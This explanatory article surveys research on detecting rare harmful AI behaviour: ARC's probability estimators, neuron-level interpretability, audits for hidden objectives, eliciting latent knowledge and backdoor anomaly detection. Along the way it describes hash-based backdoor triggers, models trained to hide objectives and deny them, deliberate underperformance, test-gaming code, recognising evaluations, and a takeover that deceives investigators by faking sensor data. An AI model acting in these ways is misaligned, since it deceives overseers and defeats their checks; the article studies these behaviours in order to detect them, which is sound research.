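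Llama-3.1-8B's harmful replies were rare enough for ordinary tests to miss. When it always chose the most likely next token, it answered only 1.6% of 313 harmful requests harmfully. When it generated 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once.

Each success is a harmful reply that a person can read, although Angell and colleagues used another AI model to judge the replies. The smallest estimates are harder to trust. For a request about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for the model Phi-4 was five in a trillion, compared with 1.5 in a thousand for the worst of 25 rewordings. The comparison runs had only 10,000 replies per prompt, too few to confirm the lower figure.

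Examples are also useful for training. ARC notes that training against an importance-sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method for outputs, which learns to sample a model's low-scoring replies and then makes them less likely. In the paper's experiments, this gave a better trade-off between average quality and the rate of bad replies.

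### Triggers that no search can find

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate the probability of a rare output without finding an input that produces it, because some dangerous inputs may be infeasible to find. ARC gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit string. The hash is easy to compute, but finding an input that produces a chosen string is practically impossible. The string's probability can still be estimated as $2^{-256}$ by treating the output as random.

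A model could use such a function as a trigger, misbehaving only when the hash of its input begins with, say, 100 zeros. Finding one of these inputs would take about $10^{30}$ tries, and gradients would not help the search, so an importance sampler would return an estimate of zero.

QLD would probably miss the trigger too. If the trigger never fires in 65,000 runs, the last layer's activations may contain no trace of it, leaving QLD nothing to extrapolate from. An estimator would have to find the trigger in the weights. The example is a good argument for such an estimator, but it doesn't support using the activation methods that Wu and Hilton tested.

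In a 2024 theory post, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers modelling the activations at every layer instead of only the last. One version describes each layer as a sum of independent features, much like a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into simpler components. ARC notes that sparse autoencoders normally learn from samples, which are unlikely to include catastrophic inputs. It worked out a way to train one on a calculated distribution that does include them.

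But this training still favours features that matter on typical inputs. A "lethality" feature might be almost useless for describing typical inputs, so the autoencoder could leave it out even though the catastrophe rate depends on it. ARC had not yet worked out how to make the training sensitive to such features. Its later estimates of rare events in random networks avoided the problem, because random weights contain no learned features to leave out.

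## Readable neurons and an audit that used readable features

ARC expects large networks to be beyond human understanding, but in October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can already understand most of the neurons in these networks. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and his earlier papers helped persuade the field that neurons were too tangled to understand.

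### The cat-and-car neuron

Interpretability researchers once hoped that each neuron would represent one concept. Many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual interpretation, which is that cats and cars shared no underlying feature, as far as anyone could tell, and the neuron just happened to respond to both.

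The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network uses combinations of neurons to represent more concepts than it has neurons. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, but a thousand form 499,500. But a cat on a chair and a cat next to some bread both turn on all three neurons, so the scheme works only for concepts that rarely occur together.

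If networks work like this, a neuron's responses reveal very little, because the network could have combined its concepts in countless other ways. Researchers therefore turned from neurons to the features that sparse autoencoders find. But a sparse autoencoder is a second model that only approximates the first.

Cammarata looked again at the cat and car images for a single thing the neuron might be detecting, and decided it was a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames, while round shapes have the opposite effect. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face. These extra cases are better evidence for the V-shape explanation than the cat and car images, because it is easy to find something that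 two pictures have in common. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars. On his account, the old description was accurate, but it was a mistake to think the combination was arbitrary.

His stronger evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1 with some ordinary improvements to its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the retrained network, which had the same size and training data. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, the neurons in the small versions should have mixed unrelated things together. Instead they were broader, such as a single neuron for cars where a larger version had separate neurons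 for many kinds of car.

When a neuron does respond to an odd mixture, he thinks the mixture usually developed gradually. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes another of his cases, a neuron that fired on "pr" but also on some encoded web addresses. When he decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words in them too.

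### What counts as one job

In 2023 a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had a language model describe what each neuron in GPT-2 XL responds to. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, these descriptions explained more than half of the variance in activation for 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, using newer tools, finds one main meaning for about 70% of the neurons in a random sample of 500.

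A sample of 500 has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so luck can't explain the difference. But both the tools and the standard have changed. Suppose a neuron's output jumps by 10 on the 1% of words that concern the *Titanic*, and also fluctuates at random on all words with a standard deviation of 1.5. The label "*Titanic*" is correct, and anyone who looked at the neuron's strongest responses would see that. Yet the label explains only 31% of the variance in the neuron's output, so the neuron would fail the 2023 test. Some of the rise from 1.7% to 70% may come from an easier test.

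Cammarata's best-known figures are for Qwen3-32B, a newer open model. He estimates that roughly 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that does one thing when its output is positive and something unrelated when it is negative counts as two clean poles. thezvi points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

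Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and says in a long note that the share depends on choices such as how weak an activation can be before it no longer counts. For example, a real *Titanic* neuron also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Another choice is what to call "one thing". Some of that neuron's seemingly unrelated responses came just before the word "boat", but his tool missed the connection because it only looked at earlier words. He nearly left the overall score out of the essay, but early reviewers wanted a rough number.

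Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks this definition of a single meaning is too loose. Several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. Cammarata had in effect already replied that the exact number matters little compared with why things share a neuron. That is reasonable as science, but the unexplained poles matter more for safety. If 3% of poles are unexplained and scattered at random, a behaviour that depends on 20 poles has a 46% chance of involving at least one of them.

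### Testing the descriptions

On 10 November, Goodfire published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its neurons on each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of those neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss (its average prediction error) by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single function or one that mattered far more than the rest.

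They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they tested, and checked what someone could do with it:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A simulation based on the description replaced the neuron's strong activations. It undid 73% of the damage that a replacement could have undone after the neuron was switched off.
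- Using the description, a model wrote text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The last result is the most impressive, because a description that only summarized known examples would be little help in writing a more extreme one. The 95% figure is less useful for rare events. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. Among a million passages, the judge would correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag about 50,000.

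Tigges and colleagues agree that some neurons are polysemantic. Their appendix includes a "Colorado" neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode. A label that mentioned only Colorado could do well in most tests and still miss the other function. The small rise in loss is limited as evidence about safety for a similar reason. It is an average, like the scores in ARC's contest, so it can hide rare behavior.

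Other research also supports reading neurons directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already shown in January that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features from sparse autoencoders, so adding an autoencoder may bring less benefit than people assumed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, and adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

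The sparsity figures in Goodfire's paper come from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needs on each token falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models get larger. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest, which leaves a reader with far more to follow.

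### Labels for the parts

Nanda's more serious objection is that labels for individual neurons can miss what the neurons do together. In an example that Hindustan Times reports, a neuron that recognizes pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires alongside one for socks. Both labels would be correct, but neither would reveal the plan. A million neurons form about 500 billion pairs, and a behaviour may depend on far more than two neurons. Even in AlgZoo's 432-weight network, clear labels for five neurons didn't show how often the network would fail.

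The number of labels is also a problem. A million neurons have two million poles, and a person who spent ten seconds on each label would need nearly three working years to read them all. AI systems already write most of the labels at Goodfire, and they will presumably do most of the reading too. An explanation can therefore be entirely in plain English even if no person has read it.

Cammarata answers both points in passages that thezvi quotes. He compares a network to a jigsaw puzzle, in which each placed piece limits where the others can go. Larger models also have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognize, so he thinks understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the part one cares about. He warns against searching directly for "deception", because the building blocks of deceptive behaviour probably have finer structure that people will find only by looking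 at the network. He says his most optimistic conclusion, that this might be most of what interpretability needs, is highly speculative.

The jigsaw argument is plausible for functions that show up in ordinary text. But one of the field's original aims was to anticipate problems before anyone had observed them, as testingthewaters (2026) notes in a reply to Goodfire in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. Goodfire wrote text that activates neurons unusually strongly, which shows that a neuron's known function can extend beyond the data. This is much weaker evidence that the neuron has no other, unknown function.

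### Four teams and a hidden objective

Labels don't have to be complete if their purpose is to raise a suspicion that someone can then test. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues used labels this way in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model on documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws, and it began to exploit others that appeared only in the documents. In effect, its objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Further training taught it to conceal this objective.

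Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Between them they used features from sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke revealing replies, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it failed. Because the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, the result doesn't show how much the readable features contributed.

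The game does show an advantage of human readers, which is that a person who comes across a strange feature can ask a question nobody had planned to ask. Nobody had told the teams what to look for, whereas ARC's estimator needs a catastrophe detector, so someone has to decide beforehand what counts as a catastrophe.

### The same game with 56 models

One model and four teams are too few to establish which tools work. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. To make the audits harder, they trained the models not to confess.

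The investigator was another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
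| A helper model that gets the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that writes the opening words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools uses the target's internals. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. Tools that use a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confessing. These tools made the investigator slightly worse on targets with stronger training against confessing.

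Readable features clearly helped in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. In one of these models, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder had shown features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the investigator to ask about AI policy. Even here, two of the text-only tools did better, with 15 of 16 each.

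In another case, the features were informative but the investigator didn't work out what they implied. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the tests. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a gap between the tool and the agent. A better investigator might have made the connection, since this one was Haiku 4.5, which is far from the strongest model now available. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about how much this investigator gained from readable features than about how useful such features could be.

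It also gives an idea of how much a clean audit lowers the chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. Suppose that chance is 10% before the audit, and the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds such behaviours 22.2% of the time, the average across tools on the hardest targets, a clean result lowers the chance only to 8%. The best tool on the easiest targets succeeded in 86.6% of runs, which would lower it to 1.5%. Real auditors would do worse, because nobody would tell them which of their ten guesses was right. Behaviours that nobody planted may also be harder to find, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge, because the narrow training used to plant behaviours changes only a small and fairly readable part of a model.

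### Looking inside before release

Developers already use a model's internals in safety assessments. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic looked for internal representations connected with recognizing tests. When it suppressed some of them, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. This suggests that the model behaved well in ordinary tests partly because it recognized them as tests, which its replies alone might not have revealed. Such methods have since become common enough that Astral Codex Ten has published a guide to them. Its list of techniques comes indirectly from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report that Anthropic published for that model in 2026.

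Readable neurons can also correct a conclusion based only on tests. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, then check that it can no longer answer questions about it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models trained this way to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it, and neurons helped to show how. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in retrained models. But they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a neuron that a person can understand isn't necessarily the best tool for an automatic check.

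All of these uses require much less of an explanation than estimating a failure rate does. In each, the explanation suggests an experiment, which provides the evidence. If a label is wrong, the experiment will usually fail and the auditor will lose some time. A missing label does more harm, because nobody runs the experiment it would have suggested.

### Two explanations of one network

A readable explanation may also fit a network perfectly without being the only one that does. Take a network with two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and two hidden neurons:

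$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1),\qquad \text{output}=h_1-2h_2.$$

The network outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. In a logical explanation, the first neuron detects that at least one input is on, the second detects that both are, and the output is 1 when at least one input is on but not both. In an arithmetical explanation, the first neuron adds the inputs, the second computes the carry, and the output is the last binary digit of the sum.

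Both explanations are correct for all four normal inputs, and both give every neuron a sensible role. Their predictions can differ on other inputs. If $a$ is 2 and $b$ is 0, the logical explanation predicts 1, since only one input is on. The arithmetical one predicts 0, because 2 in binary is 10, which ends in 0. The network outputs 0. If $a$ is 2 and $b$ is 1, the logical explanation predicts 0 and the arithmetical one predicts 1, but the network outputs −1. Someone who had checked either explanation only on the four normal inputs would have had no reason to doubt it.

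Maxime Méloux and colleagues found in 2025 that this problem is systematic. They trained very small networks on logical functions and listed every candidate explanation that met the field's usual criteria. Several subnetworks could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single subnetwork could have several interpretations. When they instead started with candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network, several algorithms could match the same network, and one algorithm could match it in several places. Something similar seems to happen in large models. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams that mapped the features of the same AI reported different results.

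Either explanation can still help an auditor find a hidden objective, provided that it leads to the right experiment. Uniqueness matters when someone relies on an explanation to predict untested behaviour, which is where the logical and arithmetical accounts differed.

ARC's approach avoids part of this problem. Its estimator works with the formula, so it doesn't depend on whether we interpret $h_2$ as a carry or as a test for two active inputs. But different advice could still produce different estimates, and a person wouldn't be able to see where they diverged.

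### Whether networks that generalize must be understandable

Much of this research assumes that networks which generalize well have structure that people can understand. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, who work on the philosophy of interpretability, call this conjecture the principle of "explanatory optimism" and argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if something like it is true.

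The conjecture has some appeal, because a network that only memorized its training data would do badly on new inputs. One that does well must have learned regularities, and people have often understood the regularities they find in nature. ARC bets only that good explanations exist, while the conjecture is that people could also understand them, so ARC's programme might still work if the conjecture is false.

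Cammarata's retrained image models are probably the best evidence for explanatory optimism, because a change that helped the deep layers learn also made them easier to read. The tests of neuron descriptions in language models support it too, at least for strong activations. Other evidence counts against it, or at least against a strong version. Gross and colleagues understood how their tiny transformers find the largest number, but couldn't find a short account of the noise in the weights. Nobody has published a complete explanation of the 432-weight network either. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah, one of the founders of the field, as saying that much of the neural network universe may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

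Some successes are also weaker evidence than they look. When researchers trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, automated scoring still rated many of the features as interpretable. A readable label can come from structure in the input text, so a study supports the conjecture only if it shows that trained networks do better than random ones.

Failures don't refute the conjecture either, since someone can always say that people haven't looked hard enough. That was a good answer for the cat-and-car neuron, which was for years an example of arbitrary mixing. It is less convincing for a network with only 432 weights, all published by its designers.

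### How much understanding to aim for

Researchers who accept this evidence still disagree about what to do next. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks fully. They planned instead to start from a concrete safety problem, try simple methods first, and measure progress on a test task. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published the same month, Leo Gao of OpenAI argued for pursuing full understanding.

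AuditBench's results support the pragmatists, since its best tools needed no theory of what happens inside the model. The earlier record of sparse autoencoders also supports them. According to Astral Codex Ten, sparse autoencoders generally failed to beat simpler methods at practical jobs such as lie detection. If the aim is to find as many problems as possible in next month's model, it makes sense to use whichever tools find the most.

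The ambitious side replies that new theories often look unhelpful at first. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* compares people who doubt the need for deep causal theories to structural engineers who say they don't need models of wind shear. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that better interpretability could greatly improve developers' ability "to set bounds on the range of possible errors", a use that simple methods don't obviously serve. Finding nine out of ten hidden behaviours in an audit is useful but doesn't set such a bound, and neither does labelling 97% of a model's neurons.

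Cammarata's essay makes the ambitious programme look less laborious, because AI agents can now examine far more neurons than any human team could. It doesn't remove the pragmatists' main worry, that researchers can spend years trying to understand models without knowing whether the work helps. But the pragmatists' remedy is also limited, because a test task needs a known right answer. That is why auditing researchers plant the behaviours they look for. If a model learned to deceive during ordinary training, researchers would have no known answer to check their findings against.

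## What an unreadable explanation says about a chess program or a takeover attempt

In chess, researchers do have a known answer to check against, the result of the game. In August 2026, in the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, a reader asked Paul Christiano what ARC's kind of explanation would look like for Leela Chess Zero or Stockfish, two programs that play far better than any person. The reader assumed nobody could find even the rules of chess in such an explanation. Christiano mostly agreed and described what it would be useful for instead.

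### Win rates without games

The first use of an explanation is to predict how often each of two chess programs would win from a given position, with less computing than it takes to play the games. If a program wins about half the time from some position, measuring its win rate to within a percentage point takes roughly 2,500 games, and the next position takes another 2,500. An estimator would need explanations of both programs, because the result depends on both. Gradient descent would find the explanation of a neural network, but people would have to write part of the explanation of a hand-coded program. Christiano conjectures that writing that part wouldn't be much harder than designing the program.

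The explanation should also help find positions where the program fails. A program plays well because certain assumptions usually hold, and anyone who could identify an assumption could look for positions that violate it. For example, a program might always count an extra rook as an advantage, which is a mistake when the rook is permanently blocked in.

An unreadable explanation of a chess-playing network wouldn't teach anyone chess. Christiano thinks an estimator might extract the rules if someone could pose a precise question whose answer was those rules, but the result would not explain them to a person. The explanation could still help a program estimate how often the network attempts an illegal move, with less computation than sampling.

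ARC can't do any of this yet. It still can't explain a network with 432 weights. Christiano expects a chess network to be about as hard to explain as a language model, even though chess avoids the problem of unknown inputs.

### A number where a person would look for a motive

The reader then asked how anyone would find out that a program had decided not to play well. A person reading a traditional explanation might find the program's goal in it. Christiano replied that the word "trying" "will never appear in any outputs from this system". The estimated chance of winning would be lower in games where the program wasn't trying, because the explanation has to capture whatever makes trying lead to wins.

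Suppose a program usually wins 60% of its games but deliberately loses whenever its opponent plays a strange opening that occurs once in 100,000 games. Ten thousand test games have a 90% chance of never including that opening. A good estimator, given the opening as input, would return a win rate close to zero. That alone doesn't show that the program is losing on purpose, since the position might be hopeless. Estimating a similar program's win rate from the same position could rule that out. But the two win rates still wouldn't show whether the program is losing on purpose or is just bad at this opening.

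The difference hardly matters for chess, because training the program to raise the number would deal with either problem. It matters more for safety, because a model that fails on purpose in one situation may be planning to do so in others.

Christiano applies the same reasoning to takeover attempts. Someone would ask an estimator for the chance that an investigation of a particular incident would find something horribly wrong, and that chance should rise sharply when the model starts to act. The estimator wouldn't report that the model is trying to take over. The imagined investigation serves the same purpose as the catastrophe detector in ARC's training scheme. As the reader put it, people could in principle carry out the investigation, but not in real time.

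A developer could use such an estimate without understanding where it came from. If the estimate is normally one in ten billion and one request raises it to one in a hundred, the developer has enough reason to stop the model and look at what it was doing. But the estimate doesn't include the plan, so the investigators wouldn't know at first what they were looking for.

### When the investigators would find nothing

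The main difficulty, which Christiano raised himself, is that a model might take over in a way that an investigation wouldn't reveal. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a model has begun a takeover, and it would fool investigators 99% of the time. The chance that they would find something wrong is then only 0.9%. If it would fool them 99.99% of the time, the chance would be 0.009%. Both estimates of what investigators would find are correct, but the more dangerous model looks safer because it is better at fooling them.

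Christiano's partial solution is to ask a harder question: what would people find if they shut down all the AI systems and ran a big investigation at the most damning moment? A cover-up that would survive most investigations may not survive that one. If it would fail half the time, the estimate in the example rises to 45%. Christiano thinks that reliable answers to such questions would give ARC most of what it wants, and that getting them would require solving the core difficulties of alignment. But he calls the approach "far from bulletproof".

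In the most extreme case, no investigation could expose the deception. In his interview with Filan, Mark Xu imagined an AI system that had killed nearly everyone and hacked every camera and heartbeat sensor to show healthy people. A lone survivor with access to every sensor ever made could not tell that anything had happened. No question about what the sensors show would reveal the deaths, so the question has to be about the people themselves.

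### The diamond in the vault

ARC calls this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. A model may have information that its overseers lack, and they want it to report that information honestly. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains why ordinary training might not achieve this. If people reward a model for answers they believe, it can do well either by telling the truth or by saying whatever they would believe. The two policies differ only where people are mistaken, and in those cases training rewards the second. Asking the model whether it is honest doesn't help, because it would answer "yes" under either policy.

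Better measurements may only postpone the problem. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* warns that if developers keep improving their measurements, their AI systems could work well for a long time and then abruptly disempower humanity.

ARC's 2022 post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a way to detect the deception without defining honesty. It describes a hypothetical diamond in a vault, some cameras, and a model that predicts very well what the cameras will show. In the training data, whenever the diamond seems to stay in the vault, it really does. In the model's predictions, millions of pixels form a diamond, every camera shows it from a consistent angle, and it hardly changes over time. Something in the weights must account for this very specific pattern. For a model with detailed knowledge of physics, the explanation might be that the cameras pick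 up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms.

Now suppose the model predicts that the diamond will still be on camera after a robbery. The robber might have swapped it for a fake between two frames of video, or tampered with the cameras. In either case the picture looks the same, but the usual explanation, that small disturbances don't move the diamond's atoms, no longer applies. ARC argues that this explanation fails even if the fake copies the diamond atom for atom, because someone has made a huge change and carefully arranged for it to leave no trace.

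Mechanistic anomaly detection would therefore find the normal reason for a pattern on trusted data, then check whether it still applies to each new input. If $f$ is the model's output and $x^*$ a new input, the aim is to find how much of the difference

$$f(x^*)-\mathbb{E}[f]$$

comes from the same sources that make $f$ vary on the trusted data.

In a toy version, a model predicts a diamond on camera if either of two internal values, $s$ and $t$, is 1, so that

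$$f=s+t-st.$$

In the trusted training data, $t$ is always 0 and $s$ is 1 in 90% of cases, so the average output is 0.9. Suppose the output on a new input is 1. To test why, a program resets $t$ to 0. If the output is still 1, the usual explanation is enough. If it falls to 0, the prediction depended on $t$, which never mattered in the trusted data. This test doesn't require knowing that $s$ stands for a diamond that stayed where it was and $t$ for a camera that shows a false picture.

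Real networks don't have two neatly separated values, and nobody knows a general way to find their equivalents. The Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview says that work on anomaly detection is mostly on hold. Its writer can't explain how the method would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, although many colleagues remain optimistic.

### Unusual but harmless

Even a perfect detector of unusual reasons would be useful only if bad behaviour usually had unusual reasons and good behaviour usually didn't. Filan raised doubts about both conditions with Xu.

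A model might check the date every day and plan to take over on day 50. Its takeover might not count as an anomaly, because it runs the same check and follows the same plan throughout. Xu pointed out that if training covers only the first 40 days, a full explanation of the model's good behaviour has to include the fact that the check "is it before day 50?" always comes out true. On day 50 it comes out false, so the explanation no longer applies and the detector raises an alarm. But the same rule would raise an alarm about a harmless model that sees the year 2024 for the first time.

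Xu thinks false alarms are manageable when new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted data. If a million samples contain no bad behaviour, a detector can flag everything that never occurred in them, and he expects a false-alarm rate of around one in a million. This seems too optimistic for a network with many rare mechanisms. A standard estimate of the chance that the next input will involve a new mechanism is the number of mechanisms seen exactly once, divided by the number of samples. If a thousand harmless mechanisms each appeared once in the million samples, the detector would raise a false alarm on about one input in a thousand. More data would lower the rate, as Xu says, but a great deal might be needed.

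The problem is harder when the world changes. Filan gave the example of an AI journalist that has to report on a coup whose leader calls it off after a day. Xu hopes that the journalist would use the same general methods as before, just as a program that has learned to add can add larger numbers than any it was trained on. The detector should raise an alarm only if the journalist switched to a different method, such as making up the news. Filan objected that for a sufficiently new problem, the reasoning stays the same only at a very high level. At that level, a model that is always waiting for a chance to take over is also doing the same thing when it acts. Xu called this "an extremely valid objection".

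Defining "the same reason" is probably the most serious problem with the idea. A detector that uses a narrow definition will flag every novelty, while one that uses a broad definition may miss a model that is scheming patiently. No one has shown that any definition in between avoids both problems.

### Tests on planted anomalies

ARC suggested backdoors as a practical test. The detector has to recognise inputs containing the trigger when they arrive, which is much easier than searching a model for an unknown trigger.

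In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) used a subtler kind of anomaly. They trained two language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions with new names.

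The score, called AUROC, is the chance that a detector rates a random anomalous case as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. These are averages over all the detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried on each task:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
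| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

The best detectors were nearly perfect on the arithmetic task, but no detector worked across all models and tasks. The population task is a slightly unfair test because, by accident, the correct answers were all "true" in the easy questions and all "false" in the hard ones. The sentiment task doesn't have this flaw, and the models had clearly learned to treat the two groups of names differently, but the best detector reached only 0.76.

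Two other findings suggest caution about high scores. In an earlier version of the data, every normal prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could do well by checking whether the name was missing. Adding more names made detection harder on nearly every task. Detectors that used the models' activations also mostly agreed, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between different methods. Running several of them would therefore add little protection, much as Lean's several kernels didn't stop the false Collatz proof.

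A newer method does much better on backdoors. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how each one affects the model's performance on trusted examples and its confidence in its answer to a new input. If the two tend to rise and fall together, the new answer probably depends on the same internal mechanisms as the trusted ones. For instance, a change that damages a network's ability to recognise wings will affect its performance on most pictures of aeroplanes, but will have little effect on its confidence about a picture it labels "aeroplane" only because of a hidden checkerboard pattern.

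On 25 combinations of image data and backdoor attack, the best version that judges inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier method. The score rises when a defence stops attacks and falls when it reduces accuracy, and doing nothing scores 0.5. A defence that cut an attack's success rate from 100% to 5% and lowered accuracy by nine percentage points would score 0.93. Keenan and colleagues set each detector's alarm threshold at the level that gave the best score, which a developer who didn't know the right answers couldn't do. When only 0.1% of the training data contained the trigger, the scores fell to 0.63 for the new method and 0.59 for the earlier one, although weaker attacks may also have left less for a defence to remove.

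The results on the language model Gemma 2 2B were better still. These are AUROC scores again:

| What triggers the backdoor | Best activation-based detector | New method |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography that suggests a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A trigger the model learned to hide from activation-based detectors | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The second row is the most impressive because the model has to infer the person's job, so there is no odd string of text to detect. But 0.982 may still be too low for rare events. If the scores of normal and anomalous cases followed bell curves of equal width, a detector that raised one false alarm per thousand normal cases would catch about 45% of the anomalies, and at one false alarm per million it would catch about 4%.

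Keenan and colleagues also found that the method separates harmless novelties from ordinary inputs. When they showed photographs of house numbers to a network that classifies animals and vehicles, the photographs formed their own groups, far from everything else. This is good evidence that the method detects differences in how a network processes its inputs. It illustrates Filan's worry too, because the house numbers were unusual but not dangerous.

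Neither study uses an explanation of the kind ARC wants. Both use a set of trusted examples instead, and the program returns a score without anyone having worked out the model's normal reason for its answers. Someone still has to vouch for the examples, including the model's reasons for its answers to them. Keenan and colleagues report that the method tolerates contamination of up to 5% of the trusted set. That wouldn't help with a model that schemes all the time, because the same scheming would produce both its good behaviour in the trusted examples and its later betrayal.

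### Who decides what counts as bad

A commenter under *Returning to ARC* objected that an explanation of a model's computation can't establish whether the model is aligned, because alignment is a relation between the model, what people intend and what then happens in the world. An assistant that follows an instruction literally might be helpful, negligent or manipulative, depending on what the person wanted and what else they would have cared about, and those facts may not be in the weights. The commenter argued that terms such as "reward" or "catastrophe detector" make the formal work look complete by assuming this problem has already been solved.

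Christiano doesn't seem to have answered this comment. The objection is correct about alignment in general, but it is weaker against ARC's immediate aim. People who disagree about what makes a good assistant can still agree that an AI system shouldn't kill them or steal the diamond. The commenter accepts that explanations could provide strong assurance about narrow properties, such as whether a system took an irreversible action without permission. Preventing takeovers might only require checking a fairly short list of such properties, though someone would have to write the list, and anything left off would go unchecked.

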